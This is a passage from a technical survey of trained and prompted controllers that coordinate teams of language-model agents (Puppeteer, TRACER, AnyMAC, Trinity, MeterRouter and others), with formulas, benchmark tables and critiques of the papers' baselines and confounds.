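The pilot used eight GPT-4.1-mini agents on complex planning tasks and on tasks with conflicting interests. The later test used 16 agents on the planning tasks, such as preparing to move an organization to a new security system. GPT models rated the answers for accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical usefulness, with total scores between 0.25 and 1.

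Sequential also scored higher than Coordinator with the open-weight models DeepSeek v3.2 (0.829 to 0.738) and GLM-5 (0.800 to 0.713). Dochkina concludes that agents do best with a little structure and the freedom to choose their roles, and recommends giving them a mission instead of assigned roles.

This freedom did not help every model. In a separate test with eight agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 when agents chose their roles and 0.574 when the roles were fixed. GLM-5 scored lower with self-chosen roles (0.519) than with fixed ones (0.574). Dochkina interprets this to mean that agents below a certain capability threshold need a rigid structure.

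The evidence for a threshold is weak and comes mainly from GLM-5, which Dochkina counts as a strong model when comparing Sequential with Coordinator. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, also did better under Sequential than under Coordinator. The explanation based on abstention is also inconsistent, because Dochkina reports that weaker models abstain too much, but GLM-5 agents abstained only 0.8% of the time, compared with 8.6% for Claude.

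### Why the coordinator scored lower

The coordinator planned once, before the other agents started, which this report calls per-task selection. Those agents then worked without seeing one another's outputs. Sequential has a fixed order but adapts slightly during the run, because each agent reads the earlier work before deciding whether to contribute. Dochkina's comparison therefore doesn't test a controller that reads the state and chooses an agent at every step. Such a controller could also let each agent read the completed work.

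Dochkina attributes Sequential's success largely to this access. Its agents see what others have done on the current task, while agents under the other protocols see a plan, a set of intentions or a record of earlier tasks. This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the case for self-chosen roles. In the direct test of roles, the gain for Claude was only 0.02, while the gap between Sequential and Coordinator was 0.108. The tests used different set-ups, so the figures are not strictly comparable. A better test would keep Sequential's order and shared outputs but assign the roles beforehand.

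Sequential also used more tokens with DeepSeek, about 47,000 per task compared with roughly 28,000 for Coordinator, an estimate based on its reported efficiency. Under Sequential, as in AutoGen's group chat, the record grows with every turn. If all 16 agents contribute, they read 120 earlier outputs in total, while Coordinator's agents read none of one another's work. Some of Sequential's advantage may therefore come from extra computation.

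The results are also uncertain because only language models judged the answers, and Dochkina acknowledges that such judges may prefer longer ones. Agents that build on one another's work could easily produce longer, more complete-looking answers. All the tasks were synthetic, so the scores don't show whether the plans would work in practice.

Abstention became common in large teams, with about 45% of agents idle in a team of 256. Quality was no better than with 64 agents, although the cost was 4.6 times as high. The tasks were simple, and the 64-agent team already scored 0.964 out of 1, so there was little room to improve.

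### Training an agent when to skip its turn

Dochkina's agents followed a prompt to decide whether to abstain. *TRACER* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains this decision in a team of two agents. A proposer answers a question, then the two alternate, with the reviewer judging the current answer and the proposer either keeping or replacing it. Each agent has a small controller that chooses whether the agent speaks or skips its turn.

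The controller doesn't read the conversation. It sees only the turn number and a vote, which rises by one when the reviewer approves the current answer and falls by one when the reviewer rejects it. For each combination of turn and vote, training keeps a running total of regret for both actions. Regret is how much better an action would have been than the current policy:

$$R(a) \leftarrow R(a) + v(a) - \sum_{a'} \pi(a')\,v(a')$$

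For the proposer, $v(a)$ is 1 if the action leaves the team with a correct answer and −1 if it leaves a wrong one. The controller then chooses each action with probability proportional to that action's total regret, counting negative totals as zero. If neither total is positive, it chooses each action with probability one half.

Suppose the proposer's controller starts in some state with equal probabilities of skipping and speaking. The current answer is right, and a new one would be wrong. Skipping is worth 1, speaking is worth −1 and the policy averages 0, so the regrets are 1 and −1. The controller will now always skip in that state. On the next question that reaches the same state, the current answer is wrong and a new one would be right. The policy always skips, so it gets −1. Skipping therefore adds no regret, and speaking adds 2. Both regret totals are now 1, and the controller returns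 to equal probabilities.

Over many questions, the proposer can learn to keep well-supported answers and replace those the reviewer rejects. The controller's choice takes almost no computation, but it depends only on the vote and the turn. Two answers with the same vote on the same turn are therefore treated the same way, even if one contains an obvious mistake.

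## Training a controller by reinforcement learning

A prompted controller keeps the same prompt and weights from one task to the next, so it does not improve with practice, but training can change that. TRACER's controllers learn when an agent should skip its turn, but their only inputs are a vote and a turn number. Puppeteer's controller takes the whole state as input, chooses from a large pool of agents, and adjusts its choices based on the outcomes of earlier runs. Dang and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS 2025, and researchers have since compared newer controllers against it.

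### How a run works

Puppeteer's agents differ in the model they use, their reasoning pattern and their tools. The reasoning patterns include splitting up a task, criticizing an answer, refining it and summarizing, and the tools include web search, a file reader and a program that runs code.

Suppose the task is a word problem with seven-digit numbers. At first the state contains only the question. The controller assigns each agent a probability and samples an agent, perhaps one that splits the problem into steps. The program adds that agent's output to the state, and the controller assigns new probabilities. An agent that runs code should now be the most likely choice. After it returns a number, a critic might be useful, or the run could end.

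The controller ends a run by picking the terminator agent, so it learns when to stop the same way it learns which agent to call. Zhang surveyed the field up to May 2026 and found no method that explicitly trains the decision to stop. Puppeteer comes close, but its stopping decision has no training signal of its own.

By default, the program explores up to three paths in parallel, each with at most four turns, and takes a majority vote of their answers. Voting can raise accuracy even without a controller, so it may account for part of Puppeteer's lead over a single model that answers once.

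Dang and colleagues' controller started as a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 that Nvidia had trained to rate answers, so it could probably tell a promising state from a poor one even before reinforcement learning.

### Learning from finished runs

The training algorithm, REINFORCE, is one of the simplest in reinforcement learning. The controller makes its choices with some randomness, and the program scores the whole run at the end. If the score is positive, the algorithm makes every choice in that run a little more likely in the same circumstances, with a bigger change for a higher score. If the score is negative, it makes those choices less likely. Over many runs, the choices that tend to lead to high scores should become the most likely.

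Let $\theta$ be the controller's adjustable weights and $R$ the return, meaning the total score of a run. The objective is the average return:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[R]$$

REINFORCE estimates how to change $\theta$ from a sample of $N$ runs. For each turn, it works out the direction in which to move the weights to make choice $a_t$ more likely in state $S_t$:

$$d_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid S_t)$$

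It then adds up the directions from all $T$ turns of run $n$ and multiplies the sum by that run's return, $R_n$:

$$g_n = R_n \, (d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_T)$$

The average of $g_1, \dots, g_N$ estimates the direction in which $J$ rises fastest, and the program moves the weights a small step that way.

The only probabilities this calculation uses are the controller's. Training therefore doesn't change the agents, and they can be closed commercial models whose weights aren't public.

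### The price of another turn

The return includes a charge for computation. At the end of a run, the answer earns $r$, which is 1 or 0 for questions with a definite answer and a score between 0 and 1 for open-ended work. Each turn $t$ costs

$$C_t = F \log\left(1 + \frac{t}{\varphi}\right)$$

where $F$ measures the tokens or computation used in that turn, and $\varphi$ is the maximum number of turns. The program works out the return backwards from the last turn, $T$:

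$$R_T = r - \lambda C_T, \qquad R_t = \gamma R_{t+1} - \lambda C_t \;\text{ for } t < T$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters compared with quality. The discount $\gamma$ shrinks later rewards slightly, which also favours short runs. Dang and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$.

Take a limit of four turns and let every turn have $F = 1$. With natural logarithms, the four turns cost 0.2231, 0.4055, 0.5596 and 0.6931, so the last costs about three times as much as the first. A run that gives a correct answer after two turns has

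$$R_2 = 1 - 0.1 \times 0.4055 \approx 0.9595$$

$$R_1 \approx 0.99 \times 0.9595 - 0.1 \times 0.2231 \approx 0.928$$

The same calculation for a correct answer after four turns gives 0.786. A wrong answer gives −0.062 after two turns and −0.185 after four, so when the controller cannot solve a task, it gets a higher return by stopping early.

Extra turns are still worthwhile if they improve the answer enough. If the team would be right 60% of the time after two turns, two more turns are worthwhile only if they raise that to at least about 74%. The exact threshold depends on the scale of $F$. An agent that uses twice as many tokens has twice the $F$, so the penalty also steers the controller towards agents that use fewer tokens.

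### Why the training signal is noisy

These returns also show a weakness of REINFORCE. Suppose that after two turns the controller is undecided, with a 50% chance of stopping, and that the answer will be correct either way. Let $z$ be a number inside the controller that raises the probability of stopping, so that $\pi(\text{stop}) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $z = 0$. At that point, the slope of the log-probability with respect to $z$ is +0.5 for stopping and −0.5 for continuing. If the program samples one run of each kind, the estimate for this choice is

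$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.928 - 0.5 \times 0.786}{2} = 0.0355$$

This raises $z$ slightly, as it should. But if the program samples only the longer run, the estimate is $-0.5 \times 0.786 = -0.393$, which is eleven times as large and in the wrong direction, because a correct but wasteful run still has a positive return. A common remedy is to subtract the average return first, so that only better-than-average runs count as successes. The formula in the Puppeteer paper doesn't do this.

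More samples reduce the noise, but each one requires running a whole team of language models. *Trinity* (2025) describes another trained coordinator, for which REINFORCE did not work well. Each of the coordinator's parameters had only a tiny influence on the reward, so the estimates were mostly noise. An evolutionary method, which tries varied versions of the coordinator and builds on the best, gave better results.

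REINFORCE also gives every choice in a run the same credit. If a programmer solves the task and a critic then adds nothing, both choices become more likely. Zhang calls this credit diffusion. The step cost helps a little, because runs without the critic have higher returns, but the controller has to encounter enough of those runs to learn the difference.

### Two pools and four datasets

Dang and colleagues tested Puppeteer with a pool of larger models, including GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama-3.1-405B, and a pool of smaller ones with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each pool, they also tested a version in which all the agents used the same model, Llama-3.1-405B in the large pool and Llama-3.1-8B in the small one. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but the comparisons between systems are still useful.

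The four datasets were:

- GSM-Hard, which has arithmetic word problems with unusually large numbers
- MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects
- SRDD, which asks for software that meets a written description
- CommonGen-Hard, which asks for coherent sentences that connect seemingly unrelated concepts

The baselines included single models and four existing methods. In Self-Refine, one agent criticizes and revises its own answer. MacNet arranges agents in a fixed graph without cycles. EvoAgent uses an evolutionary algorithm to generate teams. AFlow searches for a good workflow, written as a program, by trying many variations and running more trials on the promising ones.

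The table shows results for the large-model pool, with 1 as the maximum score. All the baselines shown use Llama-3.1-405B. "Early" and "late" refer to the beginning and end of Puppeteer's training.

| System | GSM-Hard | MMLU-Pro | SRDD | CommonGen-Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.135 | 0.760 | 0.606 | 0.812 | 0.5781 |
| Self-Refine | 0.525 | 0.600 | 0.635 | 0.703 | 0.6157 |
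| AFlow | 0.540 | 0.750 | 0.648 | 0.822 | 0.6899 |
| MacNet | 0.291 | 0.480 | 0.423 | 0.882 | 0.5187 |
| EvoAgent | 0.425 | 0.540 | 0.173 | 0.860 | 0.4994 |
| Puppeteer, one model, early | 0.540 | 0.691 | 0.626 | 0.811 | 0.6671 |
| Puppeteer, one model, late | 0.610 | 0.760 | 0.770 | 0.842 | 0.7453 |
| Puppeteer, mixed models, early | 0.660 | 0.740 | 0.619 | 0.738 | 0.6893 |
| Puppeteer, mixed models, late | 0.700 | 0.830 | 0.764 | 0.799 | 0.7731 |

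Training raised the mixed team's average from 0.6893 to 0.7731, with gains on all four datasets. The largest, over 14 points, was in software.

### Being dynamic was not enough

Dang and colleagues emphasize that the trained controller beat every baseline on average. The early controller could already choose a different agent after every turn, yet it averaged 0.6893, almost the same as the 0.6899 of AFlow, whose workflow is fixed once its search is finished. The freedom to choose agents during a run therefore did not by itself produce an advantage over a well-chosen fixed procedure.

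The systems differ in other ways, however. The mixed team could use several models, while AFlow had only Llama-3.1-405B. Puppeteer's agents also had web search and other tools, and AFlow builds its workflows from a different set of parts. In the one-model version, which removes the difference in models, the early controller scored 2.3 points below AFlow and the late one 5.5 points above it.

The early scores may include some learning, because training was continuous and the researchers divided it into two phases for convenience. A completely untrained controller might have done slightly worse.

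The early controller had no equivalent of AFlow's search, which tried many workflows. The late controller is a fairer comparison because it, like AFlow, had learned from experience. The dynamic system does better in that comparison, but the amounts of search and training were not matched, and the tools still differ. The result is encouraging for trained controllers, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from choosing at runtime and how much from better optimization.

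The teams' advantage over the single model depends heavily on the dataset. Llama-3.1-405B got 13.5% on GSM-Hard, where the main difficulty is calculating with large numbers. A code tool can do these calculations exactly, so much of the teams' advantage there may come from the tool. Without GSM-Hard, the single model averages 0.726, while the one-model team averages 0.710 early on and 0.790 after training.

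On MMLU-Pro, the same team's score rose from 69.1% to 76.0%, matching the model's score alone. Training seems to have recovered the accuracy lost to unnecessary collaboration without adding any further gain. The mixed team reached 83%, so access to different models may have mattered more on exam questions than how the controller arranged their turns.

### Little improvement with small models

The results in the small-model pool were less consistent. The baselines in this table use Llama-3.1-8B.

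| System | GSM-Hard | MMLU-Pro | SRDD | CommonGen-Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.000 | 0.525 | 0.462 | 0.699 | 0.4214 |
| AFlow | 0.290 | 0.500 | 0.636 | 0.719 | 0.5364 |
| Puppeteer, one model, early | 0.247 | 0.450 | 0.698 | 0.632 | 0.5068 |
| Puppeteer, one model, late | 0.480 | 0.520 | 0.725 | 0.734 | 0.6147 |
| Puppeteer, mixed models, early | 0.560 | 0.570 | 0.665 | 0.714 | 0.6273 |
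| Puppeteer, mixed models, late | 0.540 | 0.630 | 0.627 | 0.733 | 0.6324 |

The one-model team repeated the pattern from the large pool. It started slightly behind AFlow and finished ahead, gaining almost 11 points on average. On MMLU-Pro, it finished about level with the model alone.

The mixed team gained only half a point because its losses on GSM-Hard and SRDD nearly cancelled out its gains on the other two datasets. Dang and colleagues describe the trend as similar in the small and large pools, but this is hard to defend for the mixed team.

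Accuracy may have fallen for several reasons. Training used only 200 samples, and with six models in the pool the controller had many more agents to learn about than in the one-model version. The researchers suggest that 200 samples may be too few for some tasks, and that weaker models may need longer runs than the limit allowed. Accuracy can also fall when training succeeds, because the return counts savings as well as correct answers. If the test sets were about as small as the training sample, differences of a few points could easily be chance.

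In the small pool, a 70-billion-parameter controller directed agents with at most 14 billion parameters. Some of the early team's lead over Llama-3.1-8B could therefore come from the controller's own ability to recognize good work. A fair comparison would also include the compute used to run the controller.

### Lower token use

Token use fell during training in almost all settings. In the large pool, the controller usually learned to call the terminator sooner, so fewer agents took part. In the small pool, the number of agents stayed about the same, but the controller switched to agents that used fewer tokens. When all the small agents shared a model, the controller had few such agents to switch to, and token use showed no clear downward trend on some tasks.

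Dang and colleagues also report that performance divided by token use rose on most tasks. This ratio can rise even when answers get worse. For example, if accuracy falls by 5% and token use by 20%, the ratio rises by almost 19%.

The savings are relative to Puppeteer's own early runs, so they don't show that it used fewer tokens than AFlow or a single model. The token counts also appear to cover only the agents and not the controller, which has to run before every turn.

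### Denser graphs and more loops

As the controller learned, the communication graphs changed in two ways, which Dang and colleagues call compaction and cyclicality.

Compaction means that the graph becomes denser, with work concentrated in a few agents that the controller calls repeatedly. The density of a graph is the share of possible arrows that are present. With $n$ agents and $E$ arrows,

$$\text{density} = \frac{E}{n(n-1)}$$

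Four agents joined by four arrows have a density of $4/12 \approx 0.33$. If the controller drops two of them and the other two message each other, the density rises to $2/2 = 1$, even though fewer messages pass between agents. Density can therefore rise because the controller uses fewer agents, without any closer collaboration. The effect was strongest in the large-model pool, where the controller increasingly relied on a small group of strong agents.

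Cyclicality means that the controller returns more often to agents it has already used, as in the repair loop between a programmer and a tester. In the one-model version, such a loop is a single model alternating between reasoning patterns, much like Self-Refine but with a learned schedule.

In one example, the early controller produced several separate chains of agents, including a conversation between two of them. After training, it produced fewer paths, some with loops, and a single agent reasoning continuously replaced the conversation. Dang and colleagues present this as more efficient coordination, but it is equally an example of a controller learning that a task did not need a team. One example cannot show how often this happened, but it fits the MMLU-Pro results, where the trained one-model team did no better than the model alone.

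The researchers attribute Puppeteer's improvement to these compact, looping structures, but the evidence shows only that structure and performance changed over the same period of training. To show that the structures caused the improvement, they would need a further test, such as forbidding loops and seeing whether the trained team did worse. The reward also penalizes every extra turn, so a trend towards smaller teams is partly a result of how the researchers designed the reward.

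They varied the number of parallel paths and the maximum length of each. Increasing either beyond the default led to redundant work and higher costs, and sometimes to lower accuracy. This supports keeping teams small, but it doesn't test whether loops help.

### The missing comparison

Neither the main experiments nor the supplement tests the same agents taking turns in a fixed or random order. The supplement covers token use, performance per token and examples of the structures that emerged. It also follows Puppeteer through one task in a simulated household, with a limit of 50 turns, but gives no success rate. MacNet has a fixed structure, but it uses different agents and scored below the single model in both pools, so beating it is not a demanding test.

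Without those comparisons, it isn't clear what the controller learned. Suppose a pool has eight agents, two that each solve 80% of tasks and six that each solve 50%. A controller that picks an agent at random solves 57.5%. If it learns to always pick one of the strong agents, it solves 80%, a gain of 22.5 points without using the state at all. The concentration on a few strong agents in the large-model pool is consistent with this kind of learning, although it doesn't rule out choices that depend on the state.

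A random-order baseline would show whether choosing agents carefully matters with this pool. *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025) examines when a non-random choice among a given set of agents is worthwhile. If the agents are equally good at everything and equally expensive, choosing among them gains nothing. The best fixed order of the same agents would be a harder baseline, because it could also favour the strong ones. Reading the task or the state would appear valuable only if the controller beat that order at the same cost.

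Puppeteer's short runs leave limited room for such a lead, because in a run of four turns, at most three choices can respond to the agents' work. Elsewhere, Dang and colleagues give the default as four paths of two turns each, which would leave only one such choice per path.

Some industry systems run for much longer. Zhang considers Agent Swarm, from the Chinese company Moonshot, the clearest public example of a trained controller for a team of agents. Moonshot reports that the version in its Kimi K2.5 model can use up to 100 helpers and 1,500 coordinated steps, and that K2.6 raised the limits to 300 helpers and 4,000 steps. Such long runs give a controller many more chances to respond to new information, but Moonshot's figures do not show how much the controller's choices improve the results.

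## Controllers that also choose models, memory and spending

Puppeteer's controller chooses only which agent to call each turn. Each agent has its own model, reasoning pattern and tools. Later controllers also decide what the agent reads, which model runs it, what instructions it gets or how much it may spend. These extra choices give a controller more ways to help, but make it harder to tell which choice raised the score.

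### Choosing what the next agent reads

*AnyMAC* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) trained a controller to choose both the next agent and the earlier outputs that agent reads. A small encoder turns the question, the role descriptions and every earlier output into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The controller, a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, reads these and produces two new embeddings. It calls the role that best matches the first, and passes on the earlier outputs whose similarity to the second is above a threshold. The same agent can act several times, and a run has at most five agents.

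AnyMAC gives a correct answer after $l$ agents a reward of $\gamma^l$ and a wrong answer no reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a correct answer earns 0.729 after three agents and 0.590 after five. The main version uses $\gamma = 1$, so the number of agents doesn't affect the reward, and a more economical version uses 0.9.

With every agent running on a GPT-4 model from 2023, AnyMAC averaged 90.6% on six benchmarks. G-Designer, which sets the links before the run, averaged 89.8%, and the model alone averaged 81.7%. The gap between AnyMAC and G-Designer is hard to interpret because the baseline scores came from an earlier paper. Where a benchmark had no training set, the researchers trained AnyMAC on the first 80 test questions. HumanEval has only 164 programming problems, so AnyMAC's score on it may include problems it was trained on.

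Choosing the right agent mattered little on GSM8K. When Wang and colleagues picked each agent at random, accuracy fell from 95.66% to 94.75%, or about 12 more wrong answers on the 1,319 test questions. Choosing the earlier outputs at random lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. All the agents used the same model, so presumably even an agent in an unsuitable role could solve most school math problems.

The choice mattered more when one agent was harmful. After the researchers added an agent that consistently gave wrong or distracting answers, AnyMAC lost 1.3 points on MMLU, while some other systems lost up to 11. But G-Designer was similarly robust, so avoiding a bad agent does not require runtime adaptation.

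### Learning what to remember

A controller that reads every earlier output has more to process after each turn, and much of it may be repetitive. Rajib, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *Learning What to Retain*, trained a controller that keeps a selective memory. At each step, it does the following:

1. It reads the question and the memory, then chooses a role and one of five models.
2. It selects which stored outputs the agent reads.
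3. After the agent has replied, it decides whether to store the reply.
4. It decides whether to stop.

At the end, the model that the controller used most often writes the final answer from the stored outputs.

The decision to store an output $y$ depends on the score

$$\omega = \lambda\,\text{sim}(y, c) - (1-\lambda)\max_j \text{sim}(y, y_j)$$

where $\text{sim}$ measures the similarity of two embeddings, $c$ is the current context and the $y_j$ are the outputs already in memory. The first term rewards relevance and the second penalizes repetition, with a balance $\lambda$ set by training. Suppose $\lambda = 0.5$. An output with a relevance of 0.8 that closely repeats a stored one (0.9) scores −0.05. A less relevant output (0.6) that adds something new (0.1) scores 0.25, so it has a better chance of entering the memory.

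In tests, runs averaged three to four steps, and the controller stored 33% to 40% of the outputs. The memory therefore held little more than one output on average by the end of a run.

To train the controller, the program runs each question six times and scores each run for correctness, minus a penalty for computation. It then subtracts the average of the six scores from each score, the usual remedy for REINFORCE's problem with correct but wasteful runs.

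The table compares the accuracy of the gated-memory system with that of Puppeteer and MacNet, which arranges agents in a fixed graph. The MacNet column shows the best of six versions on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Gated memory | Puppeteer | Best MacNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 79.3% | 79.1% | 79.1% |
| GSM-Hard | 70.6% | 68.8% | 62.3% |
| MBPP | 79.6% | 74.8% | 82.7% |
| HumanEval | 89.8% | 85.2% | 86.8% |
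| MMLU-Pro | 69.3% | 68.6% | 68.0% |

The gated-memory system beat Puppeteer by 2.4 points on average, or 2.1 points when Rajib and colleagues trained each system three times. The exception to its lead is MBPP, a set of short Python problems on which all six versions of MacNet scored higher. The researchers suggest these problems are too uniform to benefit from adaptive teams. On MBPP, Puppeteer also scored lower than its own model did alone (79.0%).

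The comparison with Puppeteer does not isolate the value of memory, because all of Puppeteer's agents ran on Qwen2.5-32B, while the gated-memory system could also choose smaller models. On GSM-Hard, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 beat the 32-billion-parameter version when each worked alone. The gated-memory system cost 32% less than Puppeteer on HumanEval but 32% more on GSM-Hard.

In a more direct test, the controller and its agents received the full history. Accuracy was almost the same, at 70.3% on GSM-Hard and 89.1% on HumanEval, but the cost rose by 68% on GSM-Hard and more than doubled on HumanEval. Selective memory therefore seems to save money without improving the answers. However, turning off both memory gates, which sounds like the same change, reduced accuracy by 2.6 points on GSM-Hard and 6.3 points on HumanEval, and barely raised the cost on HumanEval. These results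 are hard to reconcile, though variation between training runs may explain some of the difference.

### Agents with different information

*Optimal-Agent-Selection* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents STRMAC, a controller for agents that share a model but have different private information. In one task, five agents each see part of a patient's hospital record, such as the medications or a summary of the stay. Together they have to predict how the stay ends, for example whether the patient goes home or into extended care.

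STRMAC's controller, a text encoder with 86 million parameters, turns the question and the history of the run into an embedding. It then calls the agent whose private information has the most similar embedding. To train it, the researchers searched for the cheapest order of agents that led to a correct answer on each training question. If no agent acts twice, five agents can form

$$5 + 20 + 60 + 120 + 120 = 325$$

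different sequences. The search abandoned a branch once it had found a correct answer, and later used the partly trained controller to suggest branches, so it had to try only 14% to 16% of the sequences. Training then moved the embedding of each state closer to that of the agent that should act next.

With Llama-3.1-70B, STRMAC predicted 64.0% of the outcomes correctly. Calling all five agents in random order gave 59.6% and used almost ten times as many tokens. But the agent with the summary of the hospital stay got 62.4% right by itself, and with Qwen2.5-32B it did slightly better than STRMAC. STRMAC most often called only that agent. A fixed rule of always doing so would have worked nearly as well, so STRMAC helped on this task mainly by leaving out the other agents.

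In the second task, the agents had to check a claim when only one of them had useful evidence. With Qwen2.5-32B, STRMAC scored 72.3%, compared with 48.5% for a random order. The right agent changes with each claim, which puts a fixed order at a disadvantage. But the controller can compare the claim with each agent's evidence before any agent acts, so much of the gain could come from a good first choice, which is a form of per-task selection.

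### Choosing a model and a role

The coordinator in *Trinity* chooses from seven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and gives the chosen model one of three roles. A thinker plans or criticizes, a worker develops the solution, and a verifier checks it. The run ends when a verifier accepts the answer or after five turns.

A language model with 0.6 billion parameters reads the full transcript to make these choices. A small added layer turns its internal representation into one score for each model and one for each role. Training adjusts fewer than 20,000 parameters. In each round, the evolutionary method tests about 32 versions of the coordinator on 16 runs each.

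On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, Trinity scored 86.2% and GPT-5 alone scored 83.8%. The advantage depended on having several turns. When limited to two, Trinity scored 82.3%, slightly below GPT-5. On three benchmarks it had not trained on, Trinity averaged 54.2%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best individual model, averaged 52.3%. These models date from 2025, and newer ones have overtaken them.

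### Writing the instructions

The Conductor also writes each worker's instructions. Its basic form fixes the whole plan before the run, so the workers' output cannot change it.

Nielsen and colleagues trained the Conductor on 960 problems. A plan received a score of 1 if the workers reached the correct answer, 0.5 if they did not, and 0 if the program could not read the plan. The Conductor learned from the results of earlier runs, though it can't react to results during a new one. In this form of per-task selection, it learned to write longer plans for harder problems, typically with two steps for an MMLU question and three or four for a programming problem.

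Training a smaller Conductor gave some evidence that the instructions matter. The 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions used the worker models in the same proportions, but the larger one scored higher. Nielsen and colleagues attribute the higher score to better instructions, but the two versions may have assigned questions to models differently, so the comparison is not conclusive.

Only the optional version of the Conductor, which can revise its plan after seeing the result, makes decisions during a run. It raised the average on three benchmarks from 61.9% to 63.0%, using less than twice as many calls. Most of the gain came from BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark on which GPT-5 did unexpectedly badly. After seeing GPT-5's results, the Conductor gave more of the work to Claude and Gemini. It did adapt during the run, but mainly by changing which models it used.

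### When a better model looks like a better team

Choosing a better model for a step can raise accuracy even if the order of the steps makes no difference. Suppose half the tasks are math and half are programming. Model M solves 80% of the math tasks and 50% of the programming tasks, and model N does the reverse. A fixed team that always uses the same model solves 65% overall. A controller that recognizes the type of task and picks the better model solves 80%.

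Now suppose the controller also changes the order in which a planner, a programmer and a tester act, but the order makes no difference, so it still solves 80%. A comparison with the fixed team would show a 15-point gain for "dynamic collaboration", though all of it would be due to the choice of model.

Trinity's results show how large this effect could be. In one experiment, the coordinator could still assign roles but had to use the same model on every turn. With the best single model, it averaged 66.0% across four benchmarks, compared with 70.4% for the full system. But no single model was best on all four benchmarks. Using GPT-5 for LiveCodeBench and MMLU and Gemini for the other two would have given an average of 69.1%, 1.4 points below the full system.

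That estimate is slightly too favourable because it relies on choosing the models with hindsight. But the coordinator probably had enough information to make a similar choice, because its internal representation was enough for a simple classifier to identify which benchmark each question came from. The coordinator may therefore have learned mainly which model suits which kind of question.

Similarly, in the gated-memory system, choosing roles at random reduced accuracy by 2.2 points on GSM-Hard and 3.9 on HumanEval, while choosing models at random reduced it by 14.0 and 18.0 points. The model comparison exaggerates the benefit of a learned choice, because the pool included a small model that solved only 26% of GSM-Hard problems on its own. Always using a good model would have avoided most of the loss.

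To separate the effect of structure from the effect of model choice, researchers need to test a fixed and a learned structure with a single model, then test both again with a learned choice of model.

### Choosing under a budget

*MeterRouter* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this test. Its controller has a maximum budget for each question. Before each turn, the controller either stops or chooses the next agent's role, its model and the earlier outputs it will read. After the call, the program subtracts the actual cost from the budget.

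The program also enforces the budget by removing models that the team can no longer afford and limiting the length of the next output. For example, if \$0.001 remains and the next agent has to read 2,000 tokens, reading them with gpt-oss-120b costs \$0.0003, which leaves enough to write about 1,180 tokens. With the cheaper gpt-oss-20b, the same \$0.001 covers the reading and about 4,630 tokens of writing. The actual limits are stricter because the program leaves a safety margin. At most 0.02% of runs exceeded their budget, but at the tightest budgets about 17% of final answers hit the length limit and counted as wrong.

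Training has two stages. The controller first imitates ready-made structures, such as chains and single agents, that gave the best results for each question and budget. It then practises on groups of eight runs, with each run earning

$$\text{correctness} - 0.05 \times \frac{\text{cost}}{\text{budget}}$$

A correct answer that uses the whole budget earns 0.95, so accuracy matters far more than saving money. The program compares each run with the average for its group, as in gated-memory routing.

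Xu and colleagues write that each decision takes account of all earlier responses, but their equations don't give the controller the text of those responses. It receives only the question, the budget, the money left, the team so far, and the lengths and token counts of earlier outputs. If two programs have the same length and cost, MeterRouter makes its next choice with the same probabilities, even if one passes its tests and the other fails.

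MeterRouter therefore adapts at runtime, but only to how much the agents have written and spent. Even this feedback may be weak when the budget is large. With a budget of \$0.05 per question, the average run cost \$0.00256, leaving about 95% unspent.

At that budget, MeterRouter answered 66.7% of questions correctly across five benchmarks. MasRouter, which chooses the structure, roles and models before the run, scored 66.8% but cost 5.5 times as much. A fixed debate using gpt-oss-120b also scored 66.7%, but cost four times as much as MeterRouter.

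### Separating structure from model choice

Xu and colleagues trained three restricted versions of MeterRouter. One could use only gpt-oss-120b, another had to arrange its agents in a chain, and the third had to arrange them in a complete graph, in which each agent reads all the earlier outputs. The full system scored 3.19 points higher than the single-model version, 7.03 higher than the chain version and 7.51 higher than the complete-graph version. Its average cost was lower than that of the chain and complete-graph versions. The table also includes the ordinary chain and complete graph, which used gpt-oss-120b too.

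| Structure | One model | Learned choice of model |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 59.3% | 59.7% |
| Complete graph | 58.2% | 59.2% |
| Learned graph | 63.5% | 66.7% |

With the model held constant, MeterRouter's learned graph was still four to five points better than the fixed graphs, so better models explain only part of its advantage. Choosing models added about three points to the learned graph and a point or less to the fixed ones.

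However, the fixed structures were weak baselines. A single gpt-oss-120b agent that wrote out its reasoning scored 63.0%, higher than either fixed structure did even with a learned choice of model. The learned graph with the same model scored only half a point higher than this single agent. Its large advantage over the chain therefore came mostly from the chain doing worse than a single agent.

The team sizes support this explanation. On MMLU-Pro, with a limit of four agents, MeterRouter used about 1.4 agents on average. At least 80% of its runs must have had only one or two agents, because more runs with three or four would have raised the average. A single agent has no links. With two, the second has to read the first before the run can stop, so a chain and a complete graph are identical. In most of these runs, the controller could therefore differ from a fixed structure only in the number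 of agents.

Larger teams may have been more useful on difficult math problems. On Omni-MATH-2, raising the budget from \$0.005 to \$0.05 increased the average team size from 1.2 to 3.1 agents, and accuracy rose from 58.0% to 65.5%. The controller used gpt-oss-120b for about 92% of the agents at both budgets, so a change of model cannot explain much of the gain, but the larger budget also allowed longer answers and more computation.

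It is also unclear what the chain and complete-graph versions could learn. Xu and colleagues say in one place that these versions learned only which models to use, and in another that only the structure was changed. If the versions could not learn when to stop or which roles to choose, the seven-point gap also includes the benefit of learning those decisions.

None of these tests compares MeterRouter with a version that plans the same kind of graph in advance from only the question and the budget. That comparison would show whether the information MeterRouter receives during a run improves its choices. Since MeterRouter never reads what the agents write, planning ahead might work almost as well.

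## Changing the team, its links and its length during a run

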